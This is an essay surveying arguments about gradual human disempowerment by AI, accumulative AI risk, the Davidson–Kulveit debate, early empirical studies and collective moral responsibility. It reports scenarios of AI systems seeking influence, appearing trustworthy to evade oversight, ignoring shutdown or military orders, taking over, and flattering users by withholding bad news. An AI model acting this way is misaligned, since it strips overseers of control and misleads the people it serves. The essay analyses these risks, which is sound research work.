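# Gradual disempowerment and accumulative AI risk: who is responsible for a slow, collective loss of control

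## Three accounts of how humanity could lose control slowly

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the human participation they depended on. A related idea, accumulative AI risk, is the risk that many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Both describe ways in which humanity could lose control of its future without an AI takeover. For example, a firm might hand its purchasing decisions to software because its competitors have, and a ministry might let a language model draft its regulations because the drafts come back in minutes. Each decision may be reasonable for whoever makes it, but the loss of control comes from the combined effect of many such decisions.

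The better-known scenario is a sudden takeover. The usual example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a superintelligence (an AI more capable than any human) the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A highly intelligent system may not have a sensible goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. So the system takes over factories and energy grids and gets rid of humans, without any malice.

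An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half matters here because people could survive in comfort and still have lost the power to decide anything. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. Engineers mostly apply the word to AI models, but it also applies to societal systems, which are large structures, such as markets and governments, that shape outcomes for everybody. Single-user alignment is the narrower condition in which each AI reliably does what its own user or owner wants.

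### Goals that are easy to measure

The earliest of the three accounts is *What failure looks like* by Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher behind the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her. Someone can persuade Bob by trying different messages and keeping whatever works, but helping him decide requires understanding what would make the choice a good one, because there is no such score to go by. Similarly, it is easier to use trial and error to reduce reported crime than actual crime, to raise reported life satisfaction than to help people live good lives, and to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources.

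Institutions already favor goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this bias because it works by trying enormous numbers of strategies against a score, and it helps much less where there is no score. People will therefore give it proxies, such as profit for value to customers or a low number of complaints for safety. A proxy works well as long as the easiest way to improve it is to achieve the real goal, but a powerful enough search will find other ways. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. A company can raise profits by manipulating its customers and capturing its regulators, while advisers mislead shareholders who hoped to do some good with the money into thinking they have.

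For a while, people notice flaws in the proxies and patch them. Christiano expects the patching itself to become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. People then hand it over to systems trained by trial and error on some measurable goal, which is itself a proxy, so the original problem recurs. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for some time, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether any of this is worse than ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls this going out "with a whimper". He says that none of the concerns are novel, and he gives no estimate of how fast proxies diverge from what people want, so the argument depends on whether the mechanism is right.

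The second part of the essay adds a more active danger. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of choosing what to do in each situation, and keeps those that score well. If the search finds a policy that tends to increase its own influence and is sophisticated enough to exploit the fact that good scores lead to wider use, that policy would score well and training would keep it. Christiano does not know how often this would happen. It might be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking and only a narrow range of goals matches what the designers intended. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

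Influence-seeking systems would then be hard to remove. An operator who gives more responsibility to the systems that seem trustworthy rewards *seeming* trustworthy. Catching the bad ones takes an overseer who understands more than they do, and once no human does, the overseer must also be an automated system, which could have the same fault. A society that is good at stopping small failures may also never see a medium-sized one that would warn it of a large one. The large failure would probably come at a moment of weakness, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, pushing others outside the conditions of their training, and frightened people would make things worse. Capable, influence-seeking systems would remain, and nobody could get rid of them. Christiano also allows for a version without bloodshed, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated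 forces ignore it.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at about even if development continues as rapidly as possible. By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop. This is much closer to the second part of the 2019 essay than to the slow drift described in the first.

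### Small harms and a final shock

Research on AI risk has long been divided between people who study extinction and people who study what they call social or ethical risks, such as misinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this separation is a mistake, because social and ethical harms can add up to an existential catastrophe. The paper contrasts two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis is that existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that the risk comes from smaller disruptions that build up and gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes a collapse beyond recovery. Climate change follows the same pattern, since the combined damage from many individually minor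 emissions may be irreversible.

To explain how small harms could do so much, Kasirzadeh turns to systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another, which other researchers have applied to financial shocks and climate tipping points. The analysis follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one model or a corrupted set of training data.
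2. **Propagation.** The effect travels along existing connections, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid.
3. **Cascade.** The effect grows on the way, either because one system builds on the flawed output of another or because a feedback loop returns the disturbance to its starting point, larger than before.
4. **Critical transition.** The whole reaches a threshold at which one more small push changes its state abruptly, much as a glass under increasing pressure holds and then shatters.

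A paperclip-making superintelligence would also go through these stages, but the disruption would come from a single system that reached every part of society and met no resistance. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt their own part of the economy, politics or the military, and these disruptions interact. For instance, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions with each cycle. Society may partly recover along the way, but its capacity to correct itself declines over the whole period.

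Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative account with a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation has survived all this when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that efforts to restore order fail, governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger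 wars. The story is meant to show that a healthier society might have survived the same attack. Its figures are illustrative and are not forecasts.

One of two objections the paper answers is that earlier civilisations collapsed and humanity carried on, so this risk shouldn't be called existential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example shows how fast trouble can spread, but it is much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, which is the point in dispute, because the world came through the pandemic.

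The other, practical objection is that nobody can track the combined effect of so many small disruptions, so the hypothesis is of little use for assessing or reducing risk. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as an advantage, because regulators can use a model that includes the connections to decide what to monitor, whereas the paperclip story is simple and elegant but leaves out most of how the world works. The reply is fair, but the paper doesn't estimate any threshold and leaves the simulations that might find one to future work. The hypothesis therefore can't yet be used to judge how close a society is to collapse.

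### Societal systems that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without the collapse. They also published a version for a leading machine-learning conference, *Position* (2025), whose full title adds that humanity "faces existential risk" from the process. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Societal systems such as governments and economies are at present fairly well aligned. They broadly produce what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
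2. Two things keep them aligned: explicit human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' implicit reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
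5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough, and together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The idea of implicit alignment sets this account apart. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed within certain bounds because they depend on people. A strike works because the factory needs its workers, and soldiers may refuse to shoot if a dictator pushes them too far. Nobody designed these limits, and they are easy to overlook because no society has ever been without them. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that present institutions are just.

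In the economy, human wishes drive demand and human labour drives supply. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain running, and can pay for it because he or she also does work that somebody wants. As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite US consumer spending, which is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of US GDP, which has stayed "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century.

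The spending figure still holds. Consumer spending was 68.2% of GDP in September 2025, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*. The share has varied more in the past than the paper's wording suggests. In the official annual series, FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, it ranges from 81.8% in 1932 to under 54% in the war year 1942.

The labour figure needs more correction. In the series it was drawn from, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, the share was 59.2% in 2019 and 56.8% in 2023, the latest year available. Other measures define income differently, so their levels are not directly comparable, but they also show a decline and are more recent. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives labour's share of nonfarm business income as 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in early 2026. The title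 of a Bureau of Labor Statistics release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, reports a further fall. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts pay and benefits at just under half of gross domestic income, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they are below half.

Kulveit and colleagues would predict a falling labour share, but AI did not start the fall. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to drop in 2001. The argument depends on human labour being indispensable, not on its share staying at 60%, and labour is still a very large part of the economy, at about half of all income.

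Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate, and AI could do both. If AI replaces nearly all human labour, wages disappear, and so does household spending unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people still live well, perhaps better than now, on dividends or state payments, but their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

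Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Recipes, customs and ideologies have always needed people to pass them on, which limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Once AI systems can produce, spread and select cultural material among themselves, that limit weakens. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives an early and nearly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began acting as a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

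Kulveit and colleagues liken a state that lived on taxes from AI companies to "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar revenue. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need helped to bring about public schooling and wider political rights. Rentier states need their citizens less. They tax little, their citizens take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. But an oil state still has to staff its police and army with people, who can refuse an order. A state with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would need far fewer people to do this work, and could stop a protest before it began.

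This could happen because each adopter of AI has good reasons to use it. A company that keeps humans in charge of every decision loses to one that does not. Software is quick to copy, while a human expert takes years to train, and human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Adoption also speeds itself up, because few people will spend years learning a trade they expect a machine to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people strengthens the case for the machine. Governments compete with rival states, and any ruler would be attracted to AI officials that do not tire or form power bases of their own. In private life, people may simply want a companion with unlimited patience.

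Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the systems would keep one another in check, with the state regulating the market and public opinion restraining the state. Systems can influence one another for harm as readily as for good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. The incentives to adopt AI are also much the same everywhere, so no system is likely to keep working well enough to correct the others.

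Their last reason, which they call shifted burdens, is the most original of the three. If AI takes most jobs, having the state share out the proceeds appears to solve the economic problem, but citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on its payments. They would lose leverage over the state and it would gain leverage over them, just as its other reasons to listen to them were fading. Giving the state power to protect people from AI-made propaganda has the same drawback, because a government that decides which messages are acceptable can shape what voters think of it. Giving voters more power over the state leaves it more exposed to whatever has gone wrong in the culture. They propose remedies, but write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

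### Where the accounts differ

In Kasirzadeh's account, an existential catastrophe requires a triggering shock and a collapse. Without the cyberattack, the world of MISTER is miserable and fragile, but it has not suffered an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither. It could happen while GDP rises, crime stays low and elections are held regularly, and could consist entirely in people's inability to change anything that matters. This makes it harder to notice and easier to dispute. Few people would deny that an irrecoverable collapse into war is a catastrophe, but a critic could accept every detail of relative disempowerment and still question whether it is so bad.

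The first part of Christiano's essay also ends quietly, but for a different reason. In it, institutions pursue the wrong measure, and a better one would help if anyone could find it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of what people want would not be enough, because an institution that no longer depends on people has little reason to act on it. The second part of Christiano's essay is closer to Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, since both involve a vulnerable moment and a cascade of failures, but it ends with AI systems in control rather than in societal collapse.

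The accounts also differ over what technical research could fix. Christiano presents both parts of his account as the problems that matter most if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Success would remove much of his worry but less of Kasirzadeh's, since the forger of deepfakes and the government that spies on its citizens both have AI that does as they ask. Kulveit and colleagues explicitly say that aligning AI with individual users is not enough, because every system could follow its instructions faithfully while humans gradually lost control of the economy, the state and culture.

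## Whether it would happen: objections, replies and evidence

Critics of gradual disempowerment mostly accept that AI could replace nearly all human labour, but they doubt that people whose AI served them faithfully would lose control. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case at length in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an essay he describes as very rough notes. Jan Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied in the comments, and the exchange shows fairly precisely where the two sides disagree.

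### Would single-user alignment be enough?

Suppose that everyone has an AI that reliably does what its user wants. Shareholders could then ask their AIs where a change in the running of their company would lead, and vote it down if the AIs predicted that they would lose all say in the company. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough to do this, even if they didn't care about the public good. Some people would stay in control as long as at least a few followed such advice.

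In the economic half of the argument, people still own land, factories and shares after wages disappear, and Davidson expects AI to invest the income for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can add AI workers by adding computers. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If wages stay above that level, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. For those who own nothing, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody depends on a new payment from the state each year.

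Kulveit replied that shares and tax-funded payments are worth something only while a state enforces the rules, so people who live on them depend more on the state. Davidson asked why they would depend on it *more*, since property already depends entirely on state enforcement. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a theft does limited damage to someone who can still earn a wage. A pensioner who loses her pension, by contrast, may starve. This seems right, and it also applies to the compulsory investment scheme, because a state that can require everyone to hold shares can also take them away.

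Index funds, which hold a small share of many companies, may also miss the largest gains if those go to companies the funds can't buy. The same co-author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter noted that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would therefore widen the gap between rich and poor humans without moving wealth from humans to AI.

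The co-author had a better argument that AI systems might be able to save. Some companies earn more than they spend despite competition and reinvest the difference, and some AI systems might do the same. They could also be hard to tax, because they could make their own consumption difficult to distinguish from business expenses. Davidson accepted that this would be a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems want, though he still expected their wages to end up close to their running costs.

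On culture, Davidson argues that people with money will still choose what they read and watch. He expects people harmed by manipulative content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who flourish. Kulveit objects that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely forms them. His example is a set of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks. If so, people can have cultural influence without wealth. But people run those accounts, and Davidson expects people to own and control the AI that produces culture too, so the example doesn't show humans losing influence to AI.

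In his most important reply, Kulveit says he expects the AI inside firms and states to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. A head of government often serves the state more than they control it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, descends from medieval customs collectors. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but now officials collect it in his name and he has practically no say. Kulveit sees two possibilities for a government's AI. If it is aligned with the state as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions that could be made without them. If it is aligned with the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

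Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, which include protecting its people. A commenter questioned the royal example, arguing that English kings did not drift into being figureheads. Charles I opposed Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs remembered this, and the execution of Louis XVI in France, when they gave up their remaining powers. On that reading, the modern equivalent would be the familiar takeover scenario, in which AI systems seize some countries by force and the rest surrender. The commenter did acknowledge a lesser cause that fits Kulveit's argument better. Many of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them were sincerely persuaded to share power.

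Part of the disagreement is about what *alignment* means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that settles conflicts between those wants in a way that is "not egregiously bad". He agrees that the problem would go away if alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson says that even under the weaker definition, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz instead treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned with its user and developer, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power.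 He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive this for long.

The critics' case depends heavily on AI giving people good advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers today, a pattern that the researcher Steve Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". An AI that follows its user's wishes may also withhold bad news that the user doesn't want to hear. Davidson includes this problem in his attempt to make the strongest argument against his own view. In this argument, customers and governments prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering truthful AI on awkward subjects, and eventually even the companies' owners have no truthful AI to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might well carry over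 to answers they can't check.

Single-user alignment therefore looks like good protection for people who already own or run something. It does less for people whose only asset was their work, since even perfect AI advice can't restore the bargaining power they have lost.

### Handing over decisions, and who keeps power

Davidson also questions whether losing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on every count. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and writes that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI "could be a grave mistake". A person who delegates to a capable agent can end up with more of what they want.

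That is true of ordinary delegation, where a shop owner can dismiss the manager, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about an arrangement that nobody can reverse. The effect of a handover on human control depends on whether people could take the decisions back, and on how they would find out that they needed to. In the discussion, Davidson moved some way towards this view, agreeing that people should plausibly demand a higher standard of alignment than the absence of power-seeking before handing over.

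Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on the post announcing Kulveit and colleagues' paper, suggesting that a gradual, peaceful disempowerment of humans could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and few people regret that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence. The comparison works best for relative disempowerment and offers little reassurance about absolute disempowerment. The aristocrats also lost influence to other humans, in societies where they remained citizens. Anyone who applies the example to AI has to argue separately that AI systems would be worthy successors, or would at least look after the people they displaced.

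Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. He accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer needed, but he finds this much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose influence than of how everyone could. The owners of capital and the heads of AI companies could gain that power without a coup, by letting competition continue.

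He doesn't see how those last few people would lose power too. A small number of states and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. Those people would have truthful AI to warn them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because anyone who breaks a deal can expect to suffer for it later. Even in the worst case, he suggests, they could shelter in a bunker while their AIs fought, then collect the winnings.

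Kulveit denies that dozens of people really control a large state or corporation. One of his co-authors suggests that control could instead be lost because powerful people knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler might settle for a hundred years of wealth and power, after which his AI does as it pleases with his domain. Anyone who takes such a deal gains an advantage in the meantime, which pressures others to take one. To cooperate, they would also have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously right way to do that.

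Davidson adds two obstacles. There might be some twenty leading AI companies across several rival blocs, so hundreds of people would have to agree. One country's AI also could not be sure that another's would keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country would refuse to allow for fear of spying. He sees a coherent threat, at least where AI is somewhat misaligned without seeking power, but events on this scale feel unlikely to him.

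The critics seem to have the stronger argument on this point. Kulveit and his co-authors describe pressures that could cause rulers and owners to lose control, but not why every one of them would. Still, most people would be little better off if the critics are right. A citizen with no influence over the state is in much the same position whether software or a dozen billionaires make the decisions. The difference matters more for remedies, since limits on human power grabs would help against the billionaires but much less against the software, and for responsibility, since people are still in control if the billionaires decide.

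### Would people notice and resist?

A slow process gives people time to respond. Davidson argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late, whereas gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it went on. During the years the process would take, people could also have millions of AI systems research alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a human. If AI was already aligned well enough to help, this research might soon improve its alignment. He concludes that much of the work on this risk can wait.

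Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the same doubt from sociology. He criticises both Kasirzadeh's accumulative account and that of Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In his reading, both accounts include feedback loops that make a risk worse but leave out those that slow it down, such as a protest that leads to a law. People appear as onlookers, and society slides towards catastrophe without organised opposition or serious conflict.

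Jedlička has historical reasons to expect both. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with a resistance movement of people it has displaced.

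People also act on what they expect, which can change the outcome. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a prediction of disempowerment could prompt people to prevent it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the mere anticipation of very advanced AI. He expects the results to differ from place to place. The European Union's tradition of job protection might soften the shock, while China's ruling party could control both the technology and what people hear about it. If so, a single worldwide slide into disempowerment would be unlikely.

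Jedlička's description of the two accounts is a little too harsh. In Kasirzadeh's example of growing surveillance, citizens do resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss revolt, but expect automated security forces to contain it. Both accounts therefore explain why opposition would fail, and Jedlička has to show that those explanations are wrong.

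Part of that explanation is that firms and countries that hold out against AI lose to rivals that don't. The Luddites fit this well, and Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters fit it less well, because a union that bargains with all the large studios at once can bind them to the same rules, so that no studio loses business to the others by following them. Competition defeats resistance only where some important competitor stays outside the rules. Within one industry or country, a law or a collective agreement can cover every important competitor. Binding rival military powers to common rules is much harder, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues is strongest in that case.

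Resistance has most force early, while people's labour is still needed, and may have least by the time the harm is obvious. This also weakens Davidson's case for waiting, because people would understand the problem better just as they were losing the means to act on it. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He doesn't claim that the unrest would succeed. It might be crushed and leave the existing order stronger.

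### What can be observed now

Figures on how many people use AI are weak evidence about disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a programmer who has AI write all of her code and may be achieving more of her own goals as a result. The post suggests combining such figures with interviews and other social research on how people use the tools. Three recent studies address disempowerment more directly, each in a different way.

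*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that risked distorting users' picture of reality, pushing them into value judgements that were not really their own, or leading them to act against their values. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this study and the gradual disempowerment paper. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. The risk became more common over the period studied, and users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings.

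The ratings are the most relevant finding because they support the worry that people will choose AI that flatters them over AI that tells them the truth. But the study measured only the potential for harm within a conversation, so it can't show what users went on to do or whether a country's citizens are losing influence over their government. If AI companies reduced such exchanges even when that lowered user approval, it would support the critics, while a continued rise driven by what customers reward would support Kulveit and colleagues.

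They expect most people to lose influence first through work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find workers in general losing their jobs. AI may not be the cause of the gap. A Statistics Canada study found that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

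An employment gap falls well short of a loss of political or economic control. Young people shut out of one occupation may enter another, and they keep their votes. The finding would be stronger evidence of disempowerment if the gap persisted as these workers grew older and firms then had no experienced staff able to check or overrule the software. The critics would have the better case if the young workers found comparable jobs elsewhere or came to own a meaningful share of the capital that replaced them.

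Nozawa and colleagues (2026), whose work Jedlička describes, placed robots with children at home and observed the children when they were separated from their mothers. The robots could not speak but offered warmth and touch. Within days, the children had formed strong bonds with the robots and turned to them for comfort. The study makes it more plausible that people will grow attached to AI and defend its place in their lives. It can't show that they will defer to AI as adults, and Jedlička thinks some may rebel against AI that feels like a controlling parent.

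None of these studies directly measures whether people can still change what large institutions do. Researchers could record how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, what consequences they face for doing so, and whether the decision then stands. They could also check whether governments that rely less on taxes from wages become less responsive to voters. If governments stayed as responsive while relying less on these taxes, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

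## Whether anyone is morally responsible when every adopter acts reasonably

People could lose control of their institutions through a long series of ordinary decisions and then find nobody to blame. In *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) call the first of their six types "diffusion of responsibility". It covers harm from technology for which no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable. When there is such a group, the other five types cover harm that the technology's makers did not expect, harm that they knowingly allowed, and deliberate attacks by criminals or states.

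Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage, but they cannot reverse the damage in the fictional example. In that example, competing technology companies sell software that advises managers, and managers find they can let it run their staff directly. Other software takes over engineering, including improving the management software. Companies that insist on keeping people cannot match their competitors' prices. Living standards rise almost everywhere, and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

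Automated companies in construction, freight, materials and manufacturing then come to prefer dealing with one another, because they negotiate faster than people. Eventually they can meet all their needs among themselves, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web". Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the web serves people or merely appeases them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down, even as it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

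Nobody in the story intends the harm, and the pressures are much like those Kulveit and colleagues describe. But Critch and Russell's first type covers harm for which no one is *uniquely* accountable, which leaves open whether many people are each partly responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible people among many contributors the "problem of many hands". A responsibility void is worse because even someone who knew every detail would find no individual who met the conditions for responsibility.

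### Ten firms

Suppose ten firms each decide whether to automate, and each gains 3 by doing so. In the first version of the case, every adoption costs all ten firms 1, including the adopter, perhaps because laid-off workers buy less. A firm is therefore 2 better off if it adopts, whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt, each gains 3, loses 10 and ends at -7, when all could have stayed at 0. Each adopter has done a total of 9 units of harm to the other firms for a net gain of 2 to itself.

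In version two, the first five adoptions do no harm, but everyone loses 10 once six firms have adopted. Firms that knew about this threshold would stop at five, since the sixth adopter would go from 0 to -7. If they all move together, or don't know about the threshold, all ten may adopt and again end at -7. A firm that then withdraws alone falls to -10 without preventing anyone's loss.

| | Each firm, if all ten adopt | A firm that alone holds back | Each of the other nine |
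|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | -7 | -9 | -6 |
| Version two | -7 | -10 | -7 |

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) sets out three usual conditions for holding someone responsible for an outcome: the person chose autonomously, the choice was a cause of the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. We also judge people differently if they could not have known what might follow.

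Version one meets all four conditions if the firms know the figures and can afford to hold back. Each adoption directly harms nine other firms, and refraining would cost the adopter only 2. Firms adopt because doing so is profitable, but that does not excuse them.

Causation is harder to establish in version two, because the loss would have happened even if any one firm had held back. Braham and van Hees use a test from legal theory for such cases. If three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, no single walker was necessary. But each belongs to a pair that could have lifted it and in which both were needed, so by this test each helped to cause the rescue. Likewise, each of the ten firms belongs to a group of six that was enough to cause the loss. A firm could have avoided being a cause by holding back, but it would have given up 3 without benefiting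 anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to demand that.

### The case that no one is responsible

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found no defensible moral principle that obliges individuals to reduce their own greenhouse gas emissions. His argument is relevant to AI because Kasirzadeh compares AI risk with climate change. One Sunday drive in a gas-guzzling car is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that an act can be a cause without being either, if it is unusual and the person intends harm, as when someone joins five others who are already pushing an occupied car off a cliff. But he thinks the Sunday driver is more like someone who pours a quart of water into a flooding river. On this view, a firm that adopts ordinary software for ordinary reasons has not caused humanity's loss of control.

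The argument works much better for version two than for version one, where every adoption does harm by itself. It also relies too heavily on what is usual. Slave ownership was once common, but that did not excuse the owners. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that owning a slave is enough by itself to harm someone, but then the argument would no longer excuse any firm whose adoption does harm by itself.

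A void can arise without any appeal to custom. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) describe two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place and have to choose between two equally likely ones. They choose differently and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had an option that made a meeting more likely. A void can also arise when everyone has a false but justified belief about the risk, which could be true of firms in version two that had good reason to think the threshold was far away.

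But Braham and van Hees don't think most collective harms are like this. Their main example is a pasture that herders ruin because each gains by grazing more animals. They conclude that every herder whose grazing contributed is responsible if he had a reasonable way to hold back. A herder isn't required to keep all his animals at home if his family would starve as a result.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter definition. They represent a decision as a tree in which agents choose at each branching point until the process ends in a yes or a no. An agent is responsible for the result if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite result whatever anyone else did. They call an outcome for which no single agent is responsible a "responsibility gap", which is the same as a void. Other philosophers use "gap" for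 harm done by a machine that is not a moral agent, when no person could foresee or control its behaviour well enough to be blamed.

Their example is the rule for launching certain American nuclear missiles. The president has to give the order, and two officers then have to turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch. If an enemy attacks and the president orders no response, nobody is responsible for the lack of one, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

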